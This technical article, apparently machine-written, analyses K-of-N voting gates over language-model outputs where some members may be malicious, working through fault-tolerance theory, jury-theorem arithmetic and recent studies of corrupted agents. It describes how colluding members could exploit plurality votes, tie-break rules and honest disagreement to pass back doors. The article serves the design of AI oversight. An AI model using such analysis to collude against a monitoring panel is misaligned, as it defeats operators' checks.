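# Majority voting and K-of-N gates over AI model outputs when some members are faulty or malicious

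## What a K-of-N gate is and what it is asked to guarantee

A K-of-N gate is a voting rule that lets an answer or action through only if at least K of N AI model instances working on the same question back it. For example, seven instances of a language model might each read a proposed change to a company's code and vote to approve or reject it. If at least four approve, a small program merges the change, so N is 7 and K is 4. Operators build such gates because any single instance may make a mistake, and because an attacker, or something that went wrong in training, may have turned one of them against the people who run it. Operators hope that a few bad votes will not matter, but how far that holds depends on what goes wrong with the instances and whether it goes wrong in several of them at once.

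Each of the seven instances is a member. A member that supplies a candidate answer or action, rather than only approving one, is a proposer. If a human programmer wrote the code change, all seven members only review it. If one of the seven wrote it, that member is the proposer, and the designer has to decide whether its approval of its own work counts towards the four. If it does, a dishonest proposer needs only three more approvals. The gate is the program that counts the approvals. In the simplest case it is a trusted gate, a single counter that we assume works correctly and counts each member once. Four out of seven is a simple majority, but K can be anything from one to N, and an operator who fears a bad merge more than a delay might require six.

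The simplest gate approves or rejects a single proposal, so every vote is a yes or a no. Often the operator has no proposal and wants an answer, so each member proposes one. For example, seven instances each work out the tax due on a transaction, and the gate releases a figure if at least K of them arrive at it. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, a 1990 paper by the computer scientist Fred Schneider, uses a small vote counter of this kind as an example. The counter adds up votes as they come in and announces the first candidate to reach a threshold. Schneider pointed out that the order of arrival cannot change the result if nobody votes twice and the threshold is more than half the number of voters. With seven voters and a threshold of three, two different answers can each collect three votes, and the first to do so wins, but a threshold of four prevents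 this. A plurality vote has no threshold and releases the answer with the most votes, even if it got only two of the seven and the other five members all gave different answers.

Self-consistency is a plurality vote in which all the members are samples of one model. A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. If an operator asks the model the same question seven times, it will usually produce seven different lines of reasoning, which may end in different answers. The operator keeps only the most frequent final answer. This is easy to set up because it needs only one model and one prompt, but it also gives the least varied panel possible, since the members differ only in their random draws.

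### Faults of members, failures of the gate

A member's mildest fault is failing to vote, because it crashes, runs out of time, or returns something the gate cannot read as a vote. The usual remedy is to assign a default vote. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) have officers treat a missing order as an order to retreat, and a code-review gate can likewise treat a missing vote as a refusal to approve. The gate also needs a deadline because, as they note, a receiver can detect a missing message only by setting one.

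An honest member that makes a mistake is worse than a silent one, because it adds a vote to the wrong side. It can follow the procedure and read the whole change, yet still overlook a bug and approve.

A Byzantine member is the extreme case, because it may do anything. It may lie, stay silent, coordinate with other Byzantine members, or review ninety-nine changes faithfully and approve a back door in the hundredth. The definition leaves out motive, so it covers both a model hijacked by an attacker and one with goals of its own. Schneider contrasted Byzantine failures with "fail-stop" ones, in which a component halts in a way that other components can detect. He thought the fail-stop assumption was good enough for most applications, but considered it prudent for life-critical systems to tolerate Byzantine failures, because a design that relies on faulty parts behaving in a particular way may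 fail when they behave otherwise. There is little reason to expect fail-stop behaviour from language models, since they tend to keep producing fluent text when they go wrong.

The letter f is the largest number of Byzantine members a design is meant to withstand. Schneider argued for stating fault tolerance as a maximum number of faulty components, not only as a failure rate, because the number makes the assumption explicit. Anyone who reads "this gate is safe with up to two Byzantine members" can ask what justifies assuming there will never be three.

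The gate itself can fail in two ways. In a false pass, it releases an output it should have stopped, such as a change with a back door. In a false block, it stops an output it should have released. In the terms of distributed computing, the study of computers that work together over a network, avoiding false passes is a safety property and avoiding false blocks is a liveness property. Owicki and Lamport (1982) defined safety properties as stating that "something bad never happens" and liveness properties as stating that "something good eventually does happen".

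Either half is easy to get alone. For example, a gate that never opens has no false passes. Choosing K is hard because raising it makes false passes rarer but false blocks more common. If the code-review gate required all seven approvals, one hostile or crashed reviewer could block every merge, and if it required only one, a hostile reviewer could merge anything. A gate abstains when it finds too little agreement to return an output. Abstaining may do little harm if a human can take over the case, but serious harm if nobody can. A plurality vote abstains only on ties, if at all, so nearly all of its failures are false passes.

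### From triplicated circuits to Byzantine generals

Voting over redundant machines is older than the integrated circuit. In January 1952 John von Neumann gave five lectures at the California Institute of Technology on how to build reliable machines out of unreliable parts, and they appeared in print in 1956. The proposal of von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, was to feed the same information into several identical machines and take the result of the majority as true. Suppose there are three machines, each wrong with probability η, and their errors are independent. At least two of them are wrong with probability

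3η² − 2η³

which for η = 0.1 comes to 0.028. Three machines that each fail one time in ten produce a wrong majority about one time in thirty-six.

Von Neumann allowed for errors in the vote counter itself. If three independent inputs are each wrong with probability η, and the counter gives the wrong output with probability ε, the overall error probability is ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³), which for any ε below one half can never fall below ε. He also showed that if ε is one sixth or more, and the machine passes its results through one such vote after another, the error probability drifts towards one half, which is no better than a coin toss. In an AI gate, a few lines of ordinary code can add up seven votes reliably enough to trust, but if a language model reads seven reviews and summarises the verdict, the gate's error rate can't fall below the model's own.

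He also stated that the favourable formula requires errors to be independent and all three inputs to be identical whenever everything works properly. Without those conditions, his upper bound on the error is ε + 3η, which is larger than the input error.

Ten years later, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) developed the idea for computers in space and military use in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*. Triple modular redundancy means building each module three times and taking a two-out-of-three vote. If a module works with probability R, the trio works with probability 3R² − 2R³, assuming that the modules fail independently and the voter does not fail. Below R = 0.5, the trio is less reliable than a single module. In their example, a computer has a 37% chance of completing its mission. Triplicating the whole computer lowers that chance to about 31%. Splitting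 it into 60 modules and voting on each raises it to 95%, because each module is reliable to begin with. The benefit of voting therefore depends on how reliable each unit already is, and so on how large a unit each vote covers.

These engineers had mostly random breakdowns in mind. Pease, Shostak and Lamport, at SRI International, turned to worst-case behaviour in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). They studied processors that have no central vote counter and must reach a common view by sending each other messages. A faulty processor C can equivocate, which means sending different messages to different recipients, such as telling A that its value is 1 and B that its value is 2. A and B can compare what they heard, but if C lies skilfully, A cannot tell whether B or C is faulty, and B cannot tell whether A or C is. Lamport later recalled that, before the paper was published,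 people generally assumed three processors could tolerate one faulty one. If faulty processors can falsify what they relay, the minimum is four, and in general 3f + 1 for f faulty processors. The 1982 paper retold the problem as a story about Byzantine generals with traitors among them. Lamport had noticed how much attention the dining philosophers, another computing problem, owed to their story.

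A trusted gate prevents this trick because each member sends only one vote to one counter. The 1980s practice of designing against the worst that f members could do still applies.

### Same input, same output

"The Byzantine Generals Problem" (Lamport et al., 1982) states that majority voting in computer systems relies on the assumption that "all the nonfaulty processors will produce the same output", which holds as long as they all use the same input. Much of the paper's method exists to ensure that they do, because a broken sensor can send different readings to different processors. Once the inputs match, the nonfaulty processors' outputs match without further effort, because they all run the same deterministic program.

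Schneider defined the machines he replicates as deterministic, meaning that the sequence of requests a machine processes completely determines its outputs, regardless of timing or anything else going on in the system. He excluded even a program that reads a changing sensor in a loop, because its output would depend on how fast the loop runs.

This assumption means that there is one correct output, the one that every healthy copy produces, and that a copy which disagrees with the rest must be broken. It also makes counting sufficient. If at most f copies are faulty and f + 1 copies give the same output, at least one of the f + 1 is healthy, so the output is correct. The scheme doesn't allow for honest error, because a component that departs from its specification is by definition faulty. For a language model, "review this change carefully" is not a specification in that sense, because it does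 not determine the answer.

Sampled language models break the assumption that honest members agree. Two instances with identical weights and prompts may follow different lines of reasoning, and one may notice a bug that the other misses. Disagreement therefore no longer shows which member is faulty, and a lone dissenter may be the only member that is right. Disagreement among honest members also gives a Byzantine member much more power, because if six honest reviewers split three to three, a Byzantine seventh decides the vote.

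"The Byzantine Generals Problem", by Lamport and colleagues, accepts that a few traitors can sway a majority vote, because they can do so only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". That is reasonable for a judgement call about attacking a city, but not for a vote on a change that contains a well-hidden security hole. Approving that change is plainly bad, yet honest reviewers split over it because the hole is hard to see. An attacker who can choose what to submit will look for such cases.

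Several honest members can also make the same error on the same question, which is called a shared mistake. In Schneider's setting, the processors are physically and electrically isolated, so their failures are independent. Seven instances of one model on seven servers are isolated in the same way, which protects them against a burnt-out chip. But they share the weights, the training data and usually the prompt, which together determine nearly everything about their answers. Agreement among f + 1 of them still guarantees that at least one is honest, but not that the answer is right.

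Switching off the randomness, so that the model always picks the most probable token, would restore the same output for the same input, at least in principle. But seven identical instances would then cast what amounts to one vote, so the gate would protect against crashes and tampering but not against the model's own errors.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument that a group of fallible but honest voters can do better than any one of them comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785 with juries and assemblies in mind. Suppose an odd number N of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter picks the correct one with the same probability p, independently of the others, and p is greater than one half. Then the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as N grows. In a formula,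 the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(N, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N − k), summed over k from (N + 1)/2 to N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of N. For N = 3 the sum is 3p² − 2p³, the same expression that Lyons and Vanderkulk used for three modules. For seven reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, it gives 96.7%. At p = 0.6 it gives 71%. If p is below one half the theorem runs backwards: seven reviewers who are each right 40% of the time reach the correct majority only 29% of the time, and adding more of them makes things worse.

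All three conditions need care when the voters are language models. Approving or rejecting a change is a choice between two options, but when a question has many possible answers, the result depends on whether the wrong votes are spread across several answers or concentrated on one. The accuracy p must exceed one half on the specific question being voted on. A model that is right 80% of the time on average may be right only 30% of the time on some hard class of questions, and a majority vote of seven such models lowers the accuracy on those questions to about 13%.

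Independence is the most fragile of the three. If all seven reviewers judge the same four changes out of five correctly and all misjudge the fifth, the gate is right 80% of the time, no more often than a single reviewer, and costs seven times as much to run. Real panels of models fall somewhere between that 80% and the 96.7%, and where they fall has to be measured.

Condorcet's theorem also assumes that every juror is honest. A malicious member can vote correctly on every routine change and wrongly on the one an attacker cares about. No single probability p of voting correctly describes such a member, so protection against it has to come from the choice of N and K.

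## Choosing N and K when f members may be malicious

We assume for now that the gate is trusted and that honest members never err, meaning they approve every good change and reject every bad one. Only the Byzantine members, of whom there are at most f, then cast wrong votes. Under these assumptions, we can work out with simple arithmetic which gates withstand the worst that f members can do.

A bad change gets no approvals from honest members, so it gets at most f approvals. If K ≥ f + 1, the malicious members cannot pass anything on their own.

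Every honest member approves a good change, so it gets at least N − f approvals even if all the Byzantine members withhold theirs. If K ≤ N − f, the Byzantine members cannot block it.

K must be at least f + 1 and at most N − f, so N must be at least 2f + 1. This means honest members must outnumber Byzantine ones. Schneider gave the same number for replicated computers, because with 2f + 1 copies of a program, most outputs are still correct after f failures.

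With the seven code reviewers, the operator can withstand two Byzantine members by setting K to 3, 4 or 5. At K = 2 the two could merge a back door by themselves, and at K = 6 they could block every merge by refusing to approve, since only five honest reviewers remain. Only K = 4 withstands three Byzantine members. No K withstands four, because it would have to be at least 5 to stop them from passing a bad change and at most 3 to stop them from blocking a good one.

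Majority voting can abruptly stop protecting against Byzantine members once they are in the majority. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) reports that when three of five Llama-3.3-70B agents were corrupted, the accuracy of their majority vote fell to 0.8% on one task and 11.1% on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five answer choices each. Random guessing would score 20% on AQuA-RAT, but a corrupted majority that coordinates does worse because it picks a wrong answer on purpose.

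### An honest majority among the approvers

K = f + 1 guarantees only one honest approval. That is enough if honest members never err and the gate only counts approvals. Some gates also use values submitted with the approvals. For example, each reviewer who approves a refund might name an amount, and the gate might pay the median. In that case the operator wants most of the approvers to be honest.

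Up to f of the K approvals may come from Byzantine members, which leaves at least K − f honest ones. Honest approvals are guaranteed to outnumber Byzantine ones only if K ≥ 2f + 1. Since K must still be no larger than N − f, the operator now needs N ≥ 3f + 1.

Schneider explained that the median is safe when at most f of 2f + 1 values come from faulty sources, because it is then either an honest value or between two honest values. Suppose three honest reviewers name $100, $105 and $110, and two Byzantine ones name $10,000. The median of the five is $110. If the gate had acted on four approvals, those for $100 and $105 and the two Byzantine ones, the median would have been $5,052.50, midway between $105 and $10,000.

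Lamport and colleagues needed 3f + 1 members to handle equivocation. Here the gate is trusted, and the extra f members are needed only to outnumber the Byzantine approvers.

| N | f | K that rules out false passes and false blocks | K that also ensures an honest majority of approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | none |
| 5 | 1 | 2 to 4 | 3 or 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | none |
| 7 | 1 | 2 to 6 | 3 to 6 |
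| 7 | 2 | 3 to 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | none |
| 10 | 1 | 2 to 9 | 3 to 9 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 to 8 | 5 to 8 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 to 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 or 6 | none |

A gate with ten members tolerates four Byzantine members, the same number as a gate with nine. The tenth member only lets the operator choose between two values of K instead of one.

These limits count the proposer's approval of its own work toward K. If the gate ignores that approval, both limits drop by one. With seven members and f = 2, a Byzantine proposer then has at most one other Byzantine member among the six voters, so K = 2 is enough to stop it. If the proposer is honest, two of the six voters may be Byzantine and withhold approval, which leaves four honest approvals, so K can be at most 4.

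### What the trusted gate saves, and what it has to do

*Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) splits a replicated service into two groups of machines. One group agrees on the order in which to process requests, and it needs 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f faulty ones because it has no trusted counter. The other group carries out the requests in that order. It needs only 2g + 1 machines to tolerate g faulty ones, and a client accepts a reply that g + 1 of them certify.

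A trusted gate replaces the machines that order requests, since it sends every member the same question and counts the votes in one place. Only the members that answer the question are still needed, and 2f + 1 of them are enough. Yin and colleagues valued this saving because the machines that execute requests are likely to cost much more than the ones that order them. The same is true of a gate over language models, where the instances cost money and counting their votes costs almost nothing. To withstand two Byzantine members, the operator pays for five instances instead of seven.

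Schneider pointed out that if a single component counts the votes, its failure can stop the whole system from producing the right output. He proposed making the counter part of the client that uses the result, so that the counter is faulty exactly when the client is. In the code-review example, the program that performs merges should count the approvals. An attacker who controls that program can already merge anything without a vote, so putting the counter there adds no new weak point.

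The gate must also verify who cast each vote. Yin and colleagues used cryptographic certificates to prove that a given number of different machines had signed the same message. Without a similar check, one Byzantine member could vote in the names of four others, so f Byzantine members could cast more than f votes.

A larger N requires more computation and also raises the risk of data theft. As Yin and colleagues noted, every added replica raises the chance that at least one has a flaw an attacker can exploit, and an attacker who wants to steal data needs to exploit only one. Going from five members to nine lets the gate withstand four Byzantine members instead of two, but it also gives four more members access to the confidential code.

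If an operator identifies and removes a Byzantine member while the gate is in use, N and the number of remaining Byzantine members both fall by one. In a panel of seven with three Byzantine members, K must be 4. After the removal, the panel has six members, two of them Byzantine, and K can be 3 or 4. If the operator removes an honest member by mistake, three of the remaining six members are Byzantine, and no K protects against that. Schneider observed that removing faulty members lets a system survive more than f faults over its lifetime, provided that they leave before too many others fail.

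### Choosing K within the range

As long as there really are no more than f Byzantine members, every K in the allowed range gives the same protection. The choice matters because f may turn out to be too low (and because honest members make mistakes, which the arithmetic so far ignores). It takes K Byzantine members to force a false pass and N − K + 1 to force a false block. These two numbers always add up to N + 1. With seven members:

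| K | Byzantine members it takes to force a false pass | Byzantine members it takes to force a false block |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |

*UpRight Cluster Services* (Clement, Kapritsos et al., 2009) builds this choice into a software library for replicated services, replacing the single f with two numbers. The system stays "right" with up to r members that take incorrect actions, and it stays "up" with up to u failures in total, including crashes. The part of the system that carries out requests then needs u + r + 1 machines. For a K-of-N gate, K is r + 1 and N − K is u. With u = 3 and r = 1, N is 5 and K is 2, so the gate still works if three members crash, or if two crash and a third returns wrong answers.

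Clement and colleagues assumed that u is at least as large as r because they expected crashes to be more common than wrong actions. This assumption leads to a low K. An operator who is mainly worried about back doors should choose a higher K. For example, a gate that requires six approvals out of seven stops a bad change even if five members are Byzantine, although any two of them can block every merge. The earlier finding that no K withstands four Byzantine members out of seven applies only to an operator who wants to prevent both bad changes and blocked merges. If blocked merges are tolerable, K = 5 stops four Byzantine members from passing anything, and K = 7 prevents false passes as long as at least one member is honest.

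A rough calculation can guide the choice. Raising K from 4 to 5 on a panel of seven prevents a false pass when exactly four members are Byzantine, but allows a false block when exactly three are. Suppose the operator thinks three Byzantine members are ten times as likely as four, and expects attackers to try both kinds of attack equally often. Then K = 5 is better if a false pass is more than ten times as harmful as a false block. That may well be true of a gate for merging code into a payment system. For a gate that has to approve an emergency shutdown, a false block is the more harmful error, so the operator should choose K near the bottom of the range.

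A gate with a high K doesn't always have to collect all N votes. UpRight can send a request to the smallest sufficient group first and involve the others only if progress is slow. Similarly, a five-of-seven gate could query five members, release the change if all five approve, and query the other two only if one of the five objects. Every release still requires five approvals, so Byzantine members gain no new way to pass a bad change. They can only object, which makes the operator collect two more votes.

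### Plurality votes

So far all honest members have voted the same way, but they can give different correct answers when a question has more than one. Suppose seven members each recommend a software package to install for some task. Five honest members name five different safe packages, and two colluders name the same malicious one. The malicious package wins a plurality vote with two votes, because each safe package gets only one.

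*SMSR* (2026), which studies language-model agents whose memory an attacker has poisoned, calls this failure the "consistent minority effect". The clean runs all produce some version of "I don't know", each worded differently, while the poisoned runs repeat the same false claim, such as a limit of $50,000. If the vote counter compares the text of the answers, the false claim can win with well under half of the runs.

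A threshold of K = f + 1 would have stopped the two package colluders, because their package would also have needed a vote from at least one honest member. The gate would have abstained, though, since no safe package got three votes either. Whether some answer must reach the threshold depends on the number of possible answers, m. If every member votes, N > m·f guarantees that some answer gets at least f + 1 votes. With four possible answers and f = 2, nine members are enough, but eight could split two-two-two-two. With two answers, the condition is N ≥ 2f + 1. With an open-ended question, m has no limit, so no panel is large enough to guarantee a result.

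If the operator uses a plurality vote, its safety depends on how far the most popular answer among honest members leads its closest rival. The f Byzantine members can do the most damage by all voting for that rival, which cuts the lead by f. The honest members' top answer is therefore certain to win if its lead among their votes exceeds f.

The operator cannot see the winner's lead among honest members, because the gate counts all votes together. But each Byzantine member can add at most one vote to the observed lead, so if that lead exceeds f, the winner must also have led among honest members. Suppose ten members with f = 2 vote 6–3–1. The winner leads by three, and even if both Byzantine members voted for it, it still beat its rival 4–3 among the honest ones.

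That does not prove that the result would have been the same without corruption. If the two Byzantine members had been honest, both might have voted for the rival, which would then have won 5–4. Corrupting a member can shift the lead by two, because the rival loses a vote and the winner gains one. If the observed lead is above 2f, corruption did not change the outcome. A result of 7–2–1 with f = 2 meets this test, because moving two votes from the winner to its rival still leaves the winner ahead, 5–4.

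A lead of exactly f among the honest members is not enough. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu and Ounis, 2026) describes a protocol in which a committee of language-model agents judges a claim and issues a certificate for its verdict. In one case, eight honest agents split 5–3 in favour of "insufficient" evidence, and two Byzantine agents voted "support", which produced a 5–5 tie. The protocol's published rule broke such ties in favour of "support", and the five "support" votes, two of them Byzantine, met its quorum of 2f + 1. The protocol therefore certified the verdict that most of the honest agents had rejected, and the attackers needed to know only the tie-break rule to bring this about.

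The quorum of five ensured that at least three of the verdict's five supporters were honest, but those three could still be a minority of the committee's eight honest members. To guarantee support from most honest members, K − f must exceed half of the N − f honest members, so K must be greater than (N + f)/2. With ten agents and f = 2, the verdict needs at least seven votes.

Xu and Ounis fixed the flaw by requiring the winner to lead by at least one vote. In their tests, this eliminated the invalid certificates and almost none of the valid ones. With three or more possible verdicts, however, the wrong one can still lead by one vote. For example, two Byzantine votes can turn honest votes of 4–3–1 into 4–5–1. Only a lead of more than f votes rules this out. Their protocol also checked whether the agents' stated reasons were similar enough. They proved that whenever this check was strict enough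 to guarantee the verdict, the verdict already led by more than f votes, so the check made the verdict no safer than counting votes could.

### Voting validity

*Exact Fault-Tolerant Consensus with Voting Validity* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) requires a voting system to output the exact plurality of the honest inputs, a property called voting validity. This is a stronger requirement than outputting a value that some honest member gave, which a threshold of f + 1 guarantees. The paper's basic setting has no trusted gate. The members, called nodes, send their votes to one another, and each counts the votes it receives.

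Xu and colleagues give an example with ten nodes, three of them Byzantine. The seven honest nodes vote 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so the output should be 0. If the three Byzantine nodes all vote for 1, every honest node sees five votes for 1 and three for 0, which is also what it could see if 1 had won fairly. Xu and colleagues proved that if honest nodes only output an answer that is strictly ahead in their own count, no algorithm can guarantee voting validity when the top answer leads the runner-up by f or fewer honest votes.

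They also expressed the limit as a number of members. Let B be the number of honest votes for the runner-up and C the number of honest votes for all answers below it. The honest favourite has at least N − f − B − C votes, so it leads the runner-up by at least N − f − 2B − C. This lead is sure to exceed f if

N > 2f + 2B + C

and the proof shows that no algorithm can promise voting validity with fewer members. In the example the right-hand side is 6 + 4 + 2 = 12, so ten nodes are too few. Thirteen would be enough, provided that the three extra nodes are honest and all vote for 0. When every honest member gives the same answer, B and C are zero, and the condition shrinks to N > 2f.

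Under this formula, honest disagreement reduces the number of Byzantine members a panel can tolerate. An honest vote for the runner-up reduces tolerance as much as a Byzantine member does, and an honest vote for any other losing answer reduces it half as much. Xu and colleagues described this as a trade-off between tolerance of faults and tolerance of dispersed votes. A panel that could tolerate three Byzantine members on a question with one obvious answer may not tolerate even one when honest members are divided.

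An operator rarely knows B and C in advance, so usually cannot tell whether a vote will be safe. Xu and colleagues designed a second protocol for this situation. It may fail to finish, but it never returns a wrong plurality. A node proposes the leading answer only if its lead in that node's own count exceeds f, and nodes output an answer after receiving f + 1 proposals for it. At least one of those proposals comes from an honest node that counted a lead above f, so the answer must have led among honest votes. In the ten-node example, answer 1 leads by only two votes, which is less than f = 3, so the protocol produces no output. A trusted gate can apply the same rule by releasing the leading answer if its lead exceeds f and abstaining otherwise.

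The rule cannot be any looser, because an observed lead of exactly f could come from a tie among the honest members plus f Byzantine votes for one side, and the counter cannot distinguish that case from a real lead.

In exchange, the protocol blocks some answers that a plain plurality vote would get right. It is guaranteed to finish only if the honest lead exceeds 2f, which requires N > 3f + 2B + C. Suppose there are ten members, f = 3, and the seven honest members vote 6–1. A plain plurality vote is certain to pick the right winner, because three Byzantine votes cannot overturn a lead of five. But if those three votes go to the runner-up, the result is 6–4 and the cautious gate abstains. The operator again has to weigh false passes against false blocks, this time by setting a margin instead of K.

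Equivocation does not help Byzantine nodes narrow the vote gap, but it can keep honest nodes from agreeing on one output, so the plain plurality protocol also needs N > 3f when there is no trusted counter. Xu and colleagues dropped this condition for networks that deliver the same message to every recipient, which is close to having a trusted gate.

They also showed that a counter can often stop early. If ten votes arrive in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 2, 3, 0, 1, a plurality vote is settled after the seventh, because 0 has five votes and no other answer could reach more than four even if it got all the rest. A gate that queries its members one at a time could skip the last three.

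If the gate abstains, Xu and colleagues suggest voting again, with members abandoning minor options so the lead can grow. A trusted gate can instead put each candidate answer to an approval vote. In the package example, every safe package would then get at least five approvals and the malicious one would get two, so any K from 3 to 5 separates them. This works only if honest members recognise a right answer they did not propose.

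### What K approvals prove

When a K-of-N gate releases an output, at most f of the K approvals came from Byzantine members, so at least K − f honest members approved it. If the gate requires five approvals out of seven and f = 2, at least three honest members approved the output.

The output can still be wrong if honest members can err. For example, if three honest reviewers overlook the same security hole and two Byzantine reviewers approve despite knowing about it, the output receives all five approvals.

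## Counting the honest members' own mistakes

Honest members make mistakes, so we now assume that each votes wrongly with probability e, independently of the others, and is as likely to approve a bad change as to reject a good one. We also assume that all f Byzantine members are present and always vote for the wrong side.

A bad change then starts with f approvals, and it passes if at least K − f of the N − f honest members approve it by mistake. The probability of a false pass is

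P(Bin(N − f, e) ≥ K − f)

where Bin(n, e) is the number of members who err out of n, if each errs with probability e. This number follows the binomial distribution, as does the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin.

A good change fails if at least N − K + 1 members refuse it. The Byzantine members supply f of those refusals, so the probability of a false block is P(Bin(N − f, e) ≥ N − K + 1 − f). With seven members and K = 4, N − K + 1 is also 4, so the two failures are equally likely. For e = 0.1 the formulas give:

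| Byzantine members | K = 4: false pass, and also false block | K = 5: false pass | K = 5: false block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27% | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.13% | 11% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.86% | 41% |
| 3 | 34% | 5.2% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 27% | 100% |

In the row with two Byzantine members, a bad change passes at K = 4 if at least two of the five honest reviewers approve it by mistake. There is a 59% chance that none of them errs and a 33% chance that exactly one does, so the bad change passes 8.1% of the time. At K = 5, three of the five have to err, which makes false passes almost ten times rarer. But a good change then needs approval from all five honest reviewers, so 41% of good changes fail.

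If honest reviewers never make mistakes, a gate with K = 4 withstands three Byzantine members out of seven. When each honest reviewer has a 10% error rate, the same gate lets through about a third of bad changes, because a single mistake among the four honest reviewers is enough. With two Byzantine members it lets through 8.1%, barely better than the 10% for one honest reviewer working alone. But the operator doesn't know which reviewers are honest, and one picked at random from these seven would approve 36% of bad changes, so the vote still removes most of the risk.

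Adding honest members can make up for the Byzantine ones. With two Byzantine members and a simple majority, the operator needs thirteen members in total to bring the failure rate back to about 0.28%, roughly the same as with seven honest members and no Byzantine ones.

Reviewers are often much worse at one kind of decision than the other, in which case each formula needs its own value of e. Suppose honest reviewers overlook a well-hidden security hole 30% of the time but refuse a good change only 2% of the time, and one of the seven reviewers is Byzantine. At K = 4, 26% of these flawed changes pass and almost no good ones fail. Raising K to 5 cuts false passes to 7%, while false blocks rise to only 0.6%. At K = 6, false passes fall to 1.1% but false blocks rise to 11%. An operator who measures only overall accuracy will miss that going from 4 to 5 prevents most false passes and adds very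 few false blocks.

All these figures assume that errors are independent. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) drops that assumption by giving its nine simulated workers two error rates, one for normal cases and one for cases where a shared failure affects them all.

### The largest Byzantine share a big vote survives

A result similar to Condorcet's holds for large panels with some Byzantine members. Suppose that a fraction b of the members is Byzantine and that honest members are right with probability p, which is 1 − e. In a very large panel, the share of correct votes will be very close to (1 − b)p. With two options, the right one wins if this share exceeds one half, which means

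b < 1 − 1/(2p)

If honest members are never wrong, the limit is one half, as before. At p = 0.9 it is 44%, at p = 0.7 it is 29%, and at p = 0.6 it is 17%. A panel of mediocre reviewers is therefore much easier to subvert than a panel of good ones of the same size.

The same condition follows from a generalisation of Condorcet's theorem. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, cites a 1989 proof by Owen and colleagues that the theorem still holds when voters differ in reliability, as long as their average reliability exceeds one half. A Byzantine member has no fixed reliability, but it can do no worse than vote wrongly on every question, so we can count it as a voter with reliability zero. The panel's average reliability is then (1 − b)p.

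With more than two options, honest mistakes may land on different wrong answers. In the best case no two of them coincide, so the attackers' chosen answer gets only the Byzantine votes. The right answer wins a plurality vote if (1 − b)p > b, or

b < p/(1 + p)

In general, let c be the share of the honest members' mistakes that match the attackers' answer. The right answer wins if b is below D/(1 + D), where D = p − c(1 − p). Setting c to 1 gives the two-option limit, and setting it to 0 gives the limit for scattered mistakes.

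| Honest accuracy p | All mistakes on one answer (c = 1) | Half on one answer (c = 0.5) | Fully scattered (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44% | 46% | 47% |
| 0.7 | 29% | 35% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 29% | 38% |
| 0.4 | none | 9% | 29% |

The last row shows that the right answer can win even when honest members are wrong more often than right, if their mistakes are scattered enough. Attackers will vote for the honest members' most common mistake, so an operator should estimate c from that mistake rather than from an average over all wrong answers. A gate that requires a majority loses some of the benefit of scattered mistakes. If p = 0.6, b = 0.3 and mistakes are scattered, the right answer gets 42% of the votes and the attackers' answer gets 30%, so a plurality vote releases the right answer but a majority gate abstains.

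Adding members helps only when b is below the limit. With two options and p = 0.7, the limit is 29%. If one member in five is Byzantine, a panel of five reaches the right majority 65% of the time and a panel of 25 reaches it 77% of the time. If two in five are Byzantine, the panel of five is right 34% of the time and the panel of 25 only 13%. An operator who sees a large majority cannot tell from the count alone which situation produced it.

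Some members might know that they are unreliable and abstain. Karge studies agents that estimate their own reliability from feedback on a series of tasks and vote only when they are confident enough that it exceeds a threshold. One half is a natural threshold for two-option questions. Byzantine members would still vote, so every honest abstention increases their share of the votes cast. Abstention still helps if the members who abstain would have been wrong more often than right. Suppose a panel of 100 has 20 Byzantine members who all vote for the wrong answer, 60 honest members with 90% accuracy and 20 honest members with 30% accuracy. On average, the right answer wins by 60 votes to 40. If the 20 weak members abstain, it wins by 54 to 26. But if a stricter rule also makes half of the good members abstain, it wins by only 27 to 23.

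### Failures over many steps

An agent that carries out a long task may depend on thousands of decisions, so even a failure rate of 0.27% per decision matters. Over 1,000 independent steps, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9973^1000, or about 93%. If one of the seven members is Byzantine, the failure rate is 1.6% per step, and the chance of at least one failure reaches 80% in only 100 steps.

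Multiplying success rates in this way assumes that failures at different steps are independent. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), which studies agents that work out sales taxes in several steps, notes that the actual share of tasks finished without a mistake can be higher or lower than the product. It is higher if errors cluster on the same hard cases, and lower if they are spread out or arise when one agent hands over to the next.

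To have a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a failure, the operator needs a failure rate of about one in 10,000 per step. If honest members err 10% of the time, a simple majority vote among thirteen of them is just enough to reach that rate. Most of those votes are unnecessary, because on an easy step the first few members agree and the rest don't change the result.

### Stopping when one answer leads by k

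A more economical gate collects votes one at a time and stops as soon as one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Let q be the probability that any single vote is right. With two options, the gate releases the wrong answer with probability

1 / (1 + (q/(1 − q))^k)

Flipping every vote in any sequence that ends with the right answer k ahead gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (q/(1 − q))^k times as likely as the flipped version. This holds for every such sequence, so the right answer is (q/(1 − q))^k times as likely to win as the wrong one.

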